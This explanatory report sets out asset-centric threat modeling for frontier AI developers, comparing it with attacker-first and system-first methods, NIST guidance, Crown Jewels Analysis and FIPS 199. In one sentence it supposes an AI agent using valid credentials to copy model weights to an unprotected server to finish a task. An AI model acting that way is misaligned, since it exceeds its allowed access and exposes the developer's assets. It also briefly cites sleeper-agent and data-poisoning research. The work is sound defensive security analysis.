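# Asset-centric threat modeling for AI developers: protecting weights, code, research and training data

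## What a frontier AI developer has to protect

Asset-centric threat modeling is a way of planning security that starts from an organization's assets, meaning anything whose theft, alteration or loss would seriously harm the organization or other people. A threat model is a structured account of what the organization is protecting, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. The analyst first lists the assets, then finds every place where people or machines keep or use them, and derives the security rules from that map. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar method, a form of risk assessment that models attack and defense for selected data within a system. In January 2025 NIST still planned to finalize the guide.

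Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The assets they have to protect follow from how they make and use a model.

### From raw data to a public service

The developer starts by collecting text, code and images from the web, licensors and contractors. It then filters out junk and duplicates and chooses a mixture, meaning the proportions of code, scientific papers, forum posts and other material that will go into training. The assets at this stage are the raw data, the cleaned data, the software that cleaned it and the mixture. Rivals can crawl the same web, so the cleaning and the mixture may be worth more than the pages.

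In pretraining, engineers run the cleaned data through a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips. The model starts as an arrangement of mathematical operations, called its architecture, filled with random numbers. A training program gives it a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly. After weeks or months, the numbers encode a great deal of what the data contained. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Because chips fail, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that includes all its weights. A long run can leave many checkpoints on disk, and the later ones are themselves capable models.

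A freshly pretrained model continues text but needs post-training to follow instructions reliably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, engineers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and a program adjusts the main model until its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges where software can check the result, for example by running tests on code. The developer then needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and automatic graders. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that post-training techniques can bring major jumps in capability without the expense of full retraining. The know-how, preference records and environments used at this stage are therefore attractive to a thief with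 a modest budget.

Evaluation comes next, though in practice it runs alongside training. Testers measure what the model can do, what it refuses to do and how it behaves under pressure. Their unpublished questions are assets because questions that leak into the training data no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. The results are also sensitive, since they may show where a model is useful for hacking or weapons work. Testers often examine a version without refusal training to see the full extent of the model's abilities, and anyone who stole that version would not need to remove the safeguards.

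Employees start using a new model well before customers do. They have it write code, run experiments and check other models' output, often as an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools). An agent that works on the codebase or the training cluster needs access, so it gets credentials, much as an engineer does.

To serve the public, the developer copies the weights to servers in several data centers, some of which belong to cloud companies, and answers requests that arrive through an app or a programming interface. Engineers compress the weights and tune the serving software to make each answer cheaper. The developer then has more copies of the weights to protect, as well as customers' conversations and the access keys that identify customers' software.

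### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm to an asset by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the asset without authorization, integrity means that nobody changes it without authorization, and availability means that authorized people can access it when they need it. NIST's *Data Confidentiality* (2023), a draft practice guide, applies confidentiality to data in storage, during processing and in transit. All three states matter for weights, which are stored on disk, loaded into chip memory while the model runs, and copied between data centers.

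The theft of a weight file is the clearest loss of confidentiality in AI. Something close to this happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies but is not a frontier developer. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, and that for a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models." It is unclear from that description how far along the models were, and therefore how useful they would be to a thief.

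Integrity fails when someone poisons a dataset. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers manipulated the output of an instruction-tuned model (one trained on examples of instructions and good responses) by inserting as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data. It also cites 2024 work in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a specific trigger appeared. These laboratory demonstrations are evidence that the attack works and can escape testing, but not that anyone has carried it out against a frontier developer.

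An attacker can destroy availability without learning any secrets or corrupting the model. Suppose an intruder gains administrator rights over the storage system in the tenth week of a twelve-week pretraining run and deletes the checkpoints and their backups. The developer has to start again, and AI Frontiers put the cost of frontier training runs in 2025 at close to $1 billion. The intruder could instead corrupt the checkpoints slightly, and the developer might not notice until the finished model performed worse than expected. That attack would damage integrity first, then availability, because the developer would lose the run.

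### Why the assets differ in kind

The stages above yield eight classes of asset. The last column of the table gives the harm that usually matters most for each class, which is a judgment and will vary between developers.

| Asset class | What belongs to it | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Checkpoints, released models, reward models, test versions without refusal training, compressed copies for serving | Theft |
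| Algorithmic insights | Architecture choices, data mixtures, training recipes, knowledge of which experiments failed | Theft |
| Source code | Data filters, training programs, serving software | Theft, hidden changes |
| Training data | Cleaned text and code, preference records, environments and graders | Alteration, theft |
| Evaluation material | Unpublished tests, results on dangerous abilities | Leaks |
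| Customer data | Conversations, uploaded files, billing records | Theft |
| Computing infrastructure | Chip clusters, storage, networks | Outage, sabotage |
| Meta-assets | Identity systems, signing keys, administrators' credentials | Theft, for the access they give |

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay that urged far stricter security on American AI companies, gave a shorter list of two key assets, model weights and "algorithmic secrets." It described a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server." A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. A thief still needs powerful chips to run the model but, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, can use it immediately, without further research.

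An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. It may take tens of thousands of lines of code or only a few sentences to express. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who obtained the core techniques before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on, if it had its own chips, data and capable engineers. A stolen insight is therefore worth a great deal to a well-equipped competitor and perhaps nothing to a criminal gang, unless the gang can sell it.

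Information that short can be stolen by listening to a conversation. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder that staff had found behind a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) cites the complaint's account that meetings in the room frequently covered proprietary research and product plans. The charge is an allegation, and what the device captured has not been published. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reported OpenAI's statement that the company lost no model weights, source code or customer data. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the loss of information discussed in the room. File-access logs can help a company check whether someone copied a weight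 file, but not what a recorder picked up.

Training data has to be protected from tampering as well as theft. If a thief copies a dataset, the developer can still train on it, though a rival may now have the same material. If someone alters the dataset, the change passes into the weights, and the developer may have to retrain to remove it. AI Frontiers warns that when a company uses one model to produce training data for the next, corruption in the first can carry over into its successors. An analyst who classifies data only by how secret it is will therefore give too little protection to a public dataset that thousands of people can edit.

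A signing key or password, by contrast, is a meta-asset, meaning that its value lies in the access it gives to other assets. The "secrets" in the Fireworks breach were meta-assets. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, explains them as confidential pieces of digital information that grant access to people or applications. The intruders had used one set of credentials to reach accounts that held more credentials, alongside the datasets and models. Greig also describes "LLMjacking," in which criminals steal access tokens and use AI services at the victim's expense, without needing access to the model's weights. Investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

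The classes also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic techniques behind them, and a training program is both source code and a written record of insights, so an analyst should expect to enter some items under two classes.

### Models the public has never seen

Crown jewels are the few assets whose compromise would defeat the organization's main purpose or cause the gravest harm. At a frontier developer, they are often models that no customer has used. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. At the time, OpenAI was also delaying by months the release of a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. A thief who took only released models would always be months behind the leading developer,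 so catching up would require stealing an unreleased model.

These models are also working tools inside the company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Without this rule, such use would presumably begin almost at once. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Such a pause lengthens the time during which the company's strongest model exists only as an internal asset.

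Security needs can delay a model's training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei on why the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. One reason was to gain time to "improve the security guarding its model weights." Improving security before pretraining makes sense because the first useful checkpoint needs protection as soon as the training program writes it.

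Internal models can also leak by accident. In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency exposed access to at least 52 internal language models at Elon Musk's xAI, according to AI Frontiers. An inventory based on xAI's public products would have missed many of them.

### The method as four questions

The asset-centric method comes down to four questions, which an analyst answers in order:

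1. What must not be lost?
2. Where is it?
3. What touches it?
4. Which rules follow?

If a developer is halfway through post-training an unreleased model, for example, it must keep the weights confidential, and would also be badly hurt if someone altered or deleted them.

Finding every copy of a model's weights can take longer than expected because the copies are spread across many systems. The current checkpoint is on the training cluster's storage, and earlier ones are on a backup system. The chips hold the weights in memory. The evaluation team may have a copy on its own servers, and the serving team may have made a compressed version to test speed. Some of these machines may belong to another company. Greig recounts that a second intrusion at Fireworks, in late October 2026, began at an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines. From there the attackers reached Fireworks'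 development machines and ran their own program on them. A map limited to Fireworks' own network would have left out the provider where the intrusion began.

The analyst then lists everything that interacts with each copy: training jobs, backup software, storage administrators, evaluators, AI agents, and the identity system that controls who may log in. A data-flow diagram helps keep track of these by showing processes, data stores, outside parties, and the data that moves between them.

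The rules come from comparing what each person or program can do with what they need to do. Evaluators usually need the model's answers but not the weights file, so they can query the model through an interface without permission to read the weights. Backup software has to copy checkpoints but doesn't need to read their contents, so it can handle encrypted files while another system holds the keys. Administrators sometimes have to delete old checkpoints, and requiring approval from a second authorized person (two-party authorization) guards against both malice and mistakes. A training job has to write large files to local storage but doesn't need to send them across the internet, so the network can block such transfers.

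How strong each barrier has to be depends on the attacker. A barrier that stops a careless contractor may barely delay a foreign intelligence service. RAND's security levels grade protection by the attacker it can withstand, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

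## Three places to start a threat model: assets, attackers or the system

An analyst can start a threat model by listing the assets an organization must not lose, by asking who might attack, or by drawing the system and looking for weaknesses in each part. Practitioners have argued about where to start for about two decades. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling for Microsoft's products in the 2000s and later wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014), thinks assets are usually the wrong place to begin.

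Shostack's magazine column *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, written at Microsoft, explains the three approaches using a house as an example. A family that starts from assets thinks about its jewelry and irreplaceable photographs, one that starts from attackers thinks about burglars, and one that starts from the design looks at the walls, the picture window and an easily climbed tree. The software equivalents of windows are the places where data comes in from outside, such as a program that opens files or a server that listens for network requests. Microsoft's teams started from the design. They drew a diagram, marked the trust boundaries (lines where data or commands pass between parts the team trusts to different degrees) and checked each element against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat such as tampering and information disclosure.

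Microsoft's training material still describes the same three approaches. According to *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, Microsoft's engineers concentrate on the system, while its penetration testers, who break into its products to find weaknesses, also study the attacker.

### Shostack's case against starting from assets

Shostack's objection came from watching people who were not security specialists. Microsoft asked each product team to model its own features instead of leaving the work to a central group. Some versions of the process had as many as eleven steps, one of which was to list the assets. Shostack (2007), in *the trouble with threat modeling*, gives the example of GDI, the Windows library that draws text and shapes on the screen. A security expert might be able to say what assets a graphics library has, but anyone else gets stuck and can't tell whether it is safe to skip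 the step. Shostack's (2008) slides for a conference talk record one complaint about the process: "We're a component, we don't have assets."

People also disagree about what counts as an asset. The magazine column defines digital assets as things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner, and warns against counting a web server as one. Yet Microsoft's training page gives servers as an example of an asset. Shostack, in *Assets, Again*, separates three meanings: things the organization wants to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones. A checkpoint at an AI company is an asset in the first two senses. A neglected test machine with a network route to the training cluster is only a stepping stone. Engineers who list both have to rank a cheap server against a model that was very expensive to train, and it isn't obvious how.

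A shared definition would not answer Shostack's other argument, which appears in the textbook and again in a 2014 blog post. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack wrote, "There's no direct line from assets to threats." A team that has written "model weights" on a whiteboard still needs another method to find out how someone could steal them. At best, the list helps the team decide what to look for in a model of the software, so Shostack asks why the team should not build that model first. Assets can help rank the threats after the team has found them.

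Not everyone at Microsoft agreed. In the blog post *threat modeling part 1*, Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman argues that all threats relate to assets, so a feature without assets has no threats. He adds that assets can be subtle, and that audio samples on their way to a sound card might be one, especially if they come from copy-protected files. This example lends some support to Shostack, since few developers would have thought to list audio samples as an asset.

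### Peterson's reply and the bank ledger

Gunnar Peterson, a security consultant, raised the main objection in a review of Shostack's book. Peterson accepted a software-first approach at a software company, but found it easier to begin with accounts, confidential data and supplier access at a bank, a healthcare company or a supply chain. One reason was that "you can engage a wider portion of the organization." The head of a bank's payments department may have nothing to say about a diagram of servers, but will have firm views on which accounts would be most damaging to lose. The other reason was that starting from assets makes it easier to link threats to their business impact.

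Shostack answered with the example of a retail bank, where money really moves between accounts only in the general ledger. Almost everything else the bank runs has some access to the ledger, from the website that shows customers their balances to the programs that calculate tax, though several layers of controls may stand in between. Even systems that should only read the ledger can often move money. An analyst who starts from the ledger and lists every route to it therefore ends up with a model of the bank's software, and has also had to bring in people who can explain the business processes.

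Shostack says people who know the software should start from it, but conceded that a consultant who reports to senior management may have to start from what is financially valuable, because those managers don't know how their systems connect. Shostack and Peterson agree that assets help to link threats to business impact. In Shostack's experience, though, assets come up only after someone has found a software problem. In a 2020 episode of SE Radio, a podcast for software engineers, Shostack was still explaining why the software-centric approach is the most beneficial.

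In *A Review of Asset-Centric Threat Modelling Approaches*, Nweke and Wolthusen (2020) take a position closer to Peterson's. They argue that assets are the obvious place to begin because most businesses already have a clear idea of their objectives and the assets they need to protect. They also acknowledge that asset-centric modeling leaves a large gap because it doesn't address insecure code or design.

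A frontier AI developer resembles both kinds of organization. It is a software company whose engineers know the training code better than anyone, but it also depends on a few files, as a bank depends on its ledger, and their theft could erase much of its lead. A bank can't cut most of its systems off from the ledger because they move and report money, whereas most systems at an AI company don't need to read the weights. If an analyst traces every route to the weights and finds hundreds, the company can close many of them, so the exercise may be worth the effort even where it duplicates a model of the software.

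### NIST's four steps

NIST's data-centric guide, Special Publication 800-154, starts from selected data instead of from assets in general. That avoids the argument over whether a server or a graphics library counts. The method has four steps:

1. Identify and describe the system and the data of interest, including where the data is, who may use it and which security goals matter most for it.
2. Identify the attack vectors, meaning the routes by which someone could get at the data in each place, and select the ones to include.
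3. Describe the security controls that could block each route, with their likely effectiveness and their costs.
4. Analyze the results together and decide which controls to adopt.

The second step partly answers Shostack's complaint, because it gives the analyst a procedure for getting from an asset to a threat. But the procedure still requires someone who knows the system well enough to name the routes.

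NIST has neither finished nor replaced SP 800-154. The comment period on the draft by Souppaya and Scarfone closed in April 2016, and in May 2026 the document history still listed only the draft of March 14, 2016. NIST's *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025), also a draft, is much narrower and applies threat modeling to systems that handle genetic data. A developer that follows SP 800-154 is relying on a ten-year-old draft, which limits the method's authority but is no reason to reject it.

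### One bucket of checkpoints, analyzed three ways

Suppose a developer keeps the checkpoints of an unreleased model in a storage bucket, which is a cloud folder with its own access rules. Every few hours, the training job writes a new checkpoint and a settings file that records the model's architecture and data mixture. An evaluation program loads the newest checkpoint for testing. A backup program copies everything to a second bucket each night, and a dashboard reads the file sizes and settings to show the run's progress. Storage administrators can change the access rules on both buckets. Three months ago, an engineer copied one checkpoint to a personal test bucket to track down a bug and forgot about the copy.

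**Starting from assets.** The analyst writes down "checkpoints" and asks who can read, change or delete them. The analyst soon finds that the second bucket holds the same weights under looser rules, and that one administrator could delete both sets. Asking where else the weights are stored may also turn up the forgotten copy, since a search of the company's storage would find few other files as large.

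*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, goes further by tracing how control over one asset gives an attacker influence over the assets that depend on it. If an attacker alters a checkpoint in the bucket, a training job that restarts from it passes the change on to every later checkpoint. The researchers also divide loss of confidentiality into four grades, from reading a whole asset to only observing when something uses it. In one of the middle grades, indirect inspection, an attacker infers an asset's properties from outside. For example, someone who can see file sizes on the dashboard could estimate how many weights the model has. The researchers argue that defenders can reuse such an analysis for many attacks, whereas if they start from one attack, they have to begin again for the next.

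But the analyst will probably overlook the settings file, because "checkpoints" was on the list and "training recipe" was not. That file could be valuable to a rival with its own chips. The evaluation program's access token is easy to miss for the same reason. Methods such as Crown Jewels Analysis, which derives the critical assets from an organization's mission, can produce a better list but can't guarantee that it is complete.

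**Starting from attackers.** The analyst might use RAND's attacker categories or write a shorter list: a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service and a resentful employee. The gang might try extortion, deleting both buckets and demanding payment for a copy it kept. The intelligence service might recruit an administrator, or copy the weights so slowly that no alarm goes off. An analyst thinking about particular people will find these sequences of steps sooner than one working from a list of files.

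But the analyst will find only what the people on the list would do. The analyst would miss someone making the bucket public by mistake, or an AI agent with valid credentials copying the weights to an unprotected server because this helps it finish a task. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) points out that makers of widely used software find it hard to estimate attackers' resources and motives, because each customer may face different attackers. A frontier developer has an easier job because it is defending its own systems, but it still has to guess what a foreign intelligence service can do.

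**Starting from the system**, the analyst draws a diagram of four programs, two buckets, the administrators and seven data flows, 14 elements in all. The usual form of STRIDE assigns six kinds of threat to each program, three to each bucket and flow, and two to outside parties such as the administrators, for a total of 53 questions. Asking about tampering with the evaluation program exposes a problem that the other approaches could easily miss. Some checkpoint formats can carry executable code, so anyone who can write to the bucket may be able to run a program on the evaluation server. Asking what the dashboard discloses leads the analyst to the settings file.

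All 53 questions look equally important. The dashboard gets as many as the training job, and the list would be the same whatever the buckets held. The forgotten copy doesn't appear because no program uses it, so nobody drew it on the diagram.

Since the blind spots differ, it makes sense to divide the work. A central security team can keep a short list of assets and search for copies of them. Engineering teams can diagram the software they know, spending most of their time on the parts that touch a listed asset and on the routes likely attackers would take. This also answers much of Shostack's objection, because engineers no longer have to work out what counts as an asset.

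### What experiments have found

There is little experimental evidence on where to start. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test, in which seven people from the automotive industry analyzed a phone app that updates vehicle software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, finding threats first and ranking them afterward. A team of four used eSTRIDE, marking the important assets on the diagram and then pursuing only threats to those assets' high-priority security goals. Each team had three hours of training and then six hours for the analysis.

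The eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues saw no significant difference in how many correct threats the teams found per unit of time or in how soon they found the important threats.

Each method was used by one team, so the difference may have come from the people. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and one person on the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late on the last day. Both teams also began by drawing the system, so the study tested adding assets to a diagram, not starting from a bare list. The more detailed diagram may itself have helped. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) reports an experiment on internet-connected devices in which people with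 a richer notation identified significantly more attack scenarios than people with an ordinary data-flow diagram.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) introduced a tool called ThreatFinderAI and tested it on a healthcare data system in which experts had already found 44 threats. The tool listed 96, including all 44. This is good evidence of coverage, but a tool that draws on a library of known attacks can list everything that might apply, while experts may leave out threats they consider unlikely. The test also compared software with people, so it can't isolate the effect of starting from assets.

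Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, came closer to comparing starting points. They screened 337 papers, found eight with suitable methods and applied three of these to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One method was organized around groups of assets and another around kinds of attack, and the third was ThreatFinderAI. The methods turned up different threats, and all gave limited help with software supply chains and human-centered security problems. Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods from a report on the results, without having done the modeling themselves. The study covered only one system at a small or medium-sized company, and that system is very different from a training cluster.

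Research on starting from the system or from attackers gives some idea of each approach's weaknesses. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE, which works systematically through a diagram of the system. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods, summarizes the result as a moderately low rate of false alarms and a moderately high rate of missed threats. The survey describes Persona non Grata, which starts from imagined attackers, as consistent and low in false alarms but able to detect only some types of threat. *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier test of Persona non Grata against STRIDE and a brainstorming card deck on aircraft-maintenance and drone-swarm scenarios, but the test included no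 asset-first method. Shevchenko and colleagues do cover OCTAVE, which builds threat profiles from an organization's assets, and call it time-consuming and vaguely documented. They recommend no single method.

Results in this field don't always replicate, either. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which a visual method beat a textual one at identifying threats, and a replication that found the two equivalent. The automotive result came from only two teams, so it could easily fail to replicate too.

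## Crown Jewels Analysis and government information classification

An analyst who starts from assets has to decide which ones to list and how strictly to protect each. MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the US government, developed Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) in the late 2000s as a way to draw up the list. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis* explains that making every computer system able to keep working during an attack would cost too much, so an organization has to know which systems its mission depends on. Government schemes for rating and classifying information deal with how strictly to protect each asset.

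### From the mission down to the machines

*Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) defines a crown jewel as a device that can cause a mission to fail if it breaks down or doesn't perform as intended. To find such devices, the analyst builds a map with four tiers. The top tier contains the mission objectives, which are the outcomes the organization wants. The second contains the operational tasks that serve those objectives, the third contains the system functions that the tasks need, such as logging users in, and the fourth contains the assets that provide the functions. A typical map has three to six objectives, 20 to 100 tasks, 25 to 125 functions and 40 to 200 assets, according to *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)* (Fitzpatrick, 2021), a briefing for hospitals facing ransomware.

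Senior managers name and rank the objectives, experienced staff describe the tasks, and IT staff and operators identify the functions and assets. The analyst has to ask all of them because, as Kertzner and colleagues observe, often nobody understands all the dependencies.

For each link in the map, the group judges what would happen to the upper item if the lower one failed. The default score is 95 if the upper item would fail too, 70 if it would work badly even with a workaround, 30 if a documented workaround would keep it working, and 0 if nothing would happen.

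The analyst can then read the map down from an objective to see what it depends on, or up from an asset to see what would fail without it. MITRE's software simulates the failure of each asset in turn and traces the effects up the map. An asset is a crown jewel if its failure causes a major objective to fail.

### A map for training and serving a model

Suppose an AI developer's mission is to train and serve a frontier model. Its two objectives are to finish the next training run on schedule and to answer customers' requests without interruption. Here is a small part of its map, with illustrative scores.

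| Asset | Function it provides | Task that needs the function | Effect if the asset fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Assigns programs to chips | Restart training after a chip fails | Training stops (95) |
| Job scheduler | Assigns programs to chips | Start more copies of the released model when demand rises | Service slows down (70) |
| Key server | Supplies the key that decrypts checkpoints | Restart training after a chip fails | Training stops (95) |
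| Main checkpoint storage | Holds the latest checkpoint | Restart training after a chip fails | Engineers use the backup (30) |
| Fault monitor | Reports failing hardware | Replace failing hardware | Training and service slow down (70) |

Crown Jewels Analysis can identify the job scheduler, which decides what runs on which chips, as a critical asset. A manager would probably name the weights and the chips instead, and the scheduler may be free software that a handful of engineers maintain. The analyst finds it by asking what it takes to finish a training run on schedule. Engineers must be able to restart the run whenever a chip fails, and a restart needs the scheduler to assign working chips. The analyst then traces the dependencies in reverse to see what a scheduler failure would disrupt. If the scheduler is down when the next chip fails, the run stops. The serving team also can't start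 more copies of the released model, though copies already running continue.

The key server is even easier to overlook because engineers need it only during a restart. Fitzpatrick notes that simulating failures can reveal assets like this, which people rarely use but the organization can't do without.

A ranking by average importance could miss it. To calculate the averages, managers first compare the objectives in pairs, and the software turns their answers into weights that add up to 1. If they consider training one and a half times as important as serving, training gets 0.6 and serving 0.4. The software then applies these weights to the scores for each task:

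- Restarting training: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0 = 57
- Replacing failing hardware: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 70 = 70

Replacing hardware gets the higher number, although only a failure to restart would defeat an objective. Fitzpatrick warns that these numerical weights don't measure impact on their own. The software can sort assets by simulated impact instead.

The result also depends on whether there are spares. *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness*, by Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo, records whether an item needs everything beneath it or only one of several alternatives. In the example, the main checkpoint storage isn't a crown jewel because the backup can replace it, and the scheduler wouldn't be one either if a second scheduler could take over. The paper applies its model to a fictional NATO scenario in which an administrator suspects that an intruder has broken into a server. Disconnecting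 the server would shut the intruder out, but it also runs the chat program that soldiers use to arrange most medical evacuations. Without a map of the dependencies, a commander could easily disconnect it just before a mission that needed evacuations.

For an AI company, the map has a serious gap because CJA looks for assets whose failure would stop the mission, and the theft of a model doesn't stop it. If someone copies the checkpoints, training continues and customers notice nothing. The weight storage therefore scores only 30 in the example. The developer can correct this by adding an objective to keep the weights away from outsiders and tracing what that objective depends on. The scheduler is again a dependency, since anyone who controls it may be able to run a program on the machines that have the weights in memory. MITRE's analysts have long known about the problem. Fitzpatrick cites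 a 2009 MITRE report on extending a related method to confidentiality.

### How FIPS 199 rates information

US federal agencies rate theft, tampering and outages separately. They follow FIPS 199, which NIST published as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) and has not revised since. For each type of information, an agency asks how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do:

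- **Low:** a limited effect. The organization can still do its main work, but noticeably less well.
- **Moderate:** a serious effect, such as significant financial loss or a significant drop in how well the organization does its main work.
- **High:** a severe or catastrophic effect. The organization can't perform at least one of its main functions, for example, or people die.

NIST writes the result, called a security category (SC), like this:

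SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

An AI developer might rate bug reports low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and have a test server that holds nothing else. An engineer then copies a checkpoint of an unreleased model to the server. The developer rates checkpoints high for confidentiality because a thief could use the model, and high for integrity because an alteration could pass into every later checkpoint. It rates them moderate for availability because a short loss of access would delay the training run but not end it.

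SC bug reports = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

SC checkpoints = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

For each security goal, a system takes the highest rating of any information it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark. The test server therefore ends up with the same rating as the checkpoint:

SC test server = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

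One file has raised the requirements for the whole server. The developer can delete the file or protect the bug reports as strictly as its best model. If it kept all its work on one shared system, it would have to apply the strictest rules to everyone, including people who never touch a checkpoint. This is a good reason to put the checkpoints on a separate system and leave the bug reports on one that is cheap to run and easy to use. *RA-02 Security Categorization*, a copy of a NIST security rule, similarly advises organizations to consider moving higher-impact systems into separate domains and restricting network access to them.

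The ratings also apply to meta-assets. Under NIST's rules, password files and key-management data need the same level of protection as the most sensitive information on the system. The key server in the earlier example would be rated high for confidentiality, even if it held only a few kilobytes.

Managers can raise a rating when the formula sets it too low. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data that needs no confidentiality and routine office data that rates low. Its confidentiality rating therefore starts at low, but the managers raise it to moderate because a breach could also disclose information about the system itself.

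FIPS 199 is less useful for ranking a frontier developer's most valuable assets, because many of them would be rated high. A companion NIST guide suggests ratings for common types of federal information, and *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) is an early draft of an update to it. An AI company would probably have to write its own entries for assets such as checkpoints and reward models.

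### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, explains how the government restricts access to classified information. An official classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance for that level, and an official must also decide that the person has a "need to know" the information. More than four million people have clearances, so without the need-to-know rule, far too many people would be able to read many secrets.

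Officials can also restrict information within a level by putting it in a compartment. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may then be able to read one program's files but not another's. An AI developer could do the same with its research. Two researchers might both be trusted with the most sensitive work, but one works on the data mixture and the other on making the model cheaper to serve. If each can access only their own project, a thief who steals one researcher's password doesn't get both sets of secrets.

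Compartments also make it harder to keep track of what exists. Goitein recounts that in 2011 the Pentagon's list of code names for its most restricted programs was 300 pages long. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, said that only God could see all of the programs. A developer that divides up its research still needs to let a few people see the whole inventory so that they can analyze it.

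### Where information lives

A rating is of little use if the organization doesn't know where the information is. OCTAVE Allegro, a streamlined version of the OCTAVE method, helps with this. Caralli, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro*, use the word "container" for anything that stores, transports or processes an information asset. Containers can be technical, physical or human, and the analyst lists those outside the organization as well as those inside it. For the data mixture of an unreleased model, the list might look like this:

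| Type of container | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Settings file next to the checkpoints | A cloud provider's servers |
| Physical | Whiteboards, printed notes | Papers at a consultant's office |
| People | Researchers who chose the mixture | Former employees |

The mixture inherits the weaknesses of every container on the list, so encrypting the settings file doesn't protect the copy on the whiteboard. A person can also be the only container. In Caralli and colleagues' example, John Smith has never written down the specifications for his company's widgets and is talking about leaving. If he goes, the company can't make widgets. An AI researcher may likewise be the only one who remembers why a series of experiments failed, and a confidentiality rule won't prevent that knowledge from being lost.

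This gives the analyst a way to get from assets to threats, which Shostack found lacking in asset-centric methods. For each container, the analyst writes down who might act, how they would gain access, what their motive would be and what would happen to the information. Listing the people who know a secret at least prompts the analyst to ask where they discuss it, whereas a list of files would not have led anyone to the conference room where OpenAI's staff found a recorder.

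### Missing assets and old maps

CJA depends on people's judgment, and Carter and Kertzner (2023) acknowledge in *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* that long experience with a system can leave people with mistaken ideas about which parts are critical. They try to limit this bias by asking about one link at a time, such as how the loss of one function would affect one task, and by having the group agree on every score. This should make it harder to inflate the importance of a favorite system, but it won't help with an asset that nobody put on the map, and the group can still agree on a wrong score.

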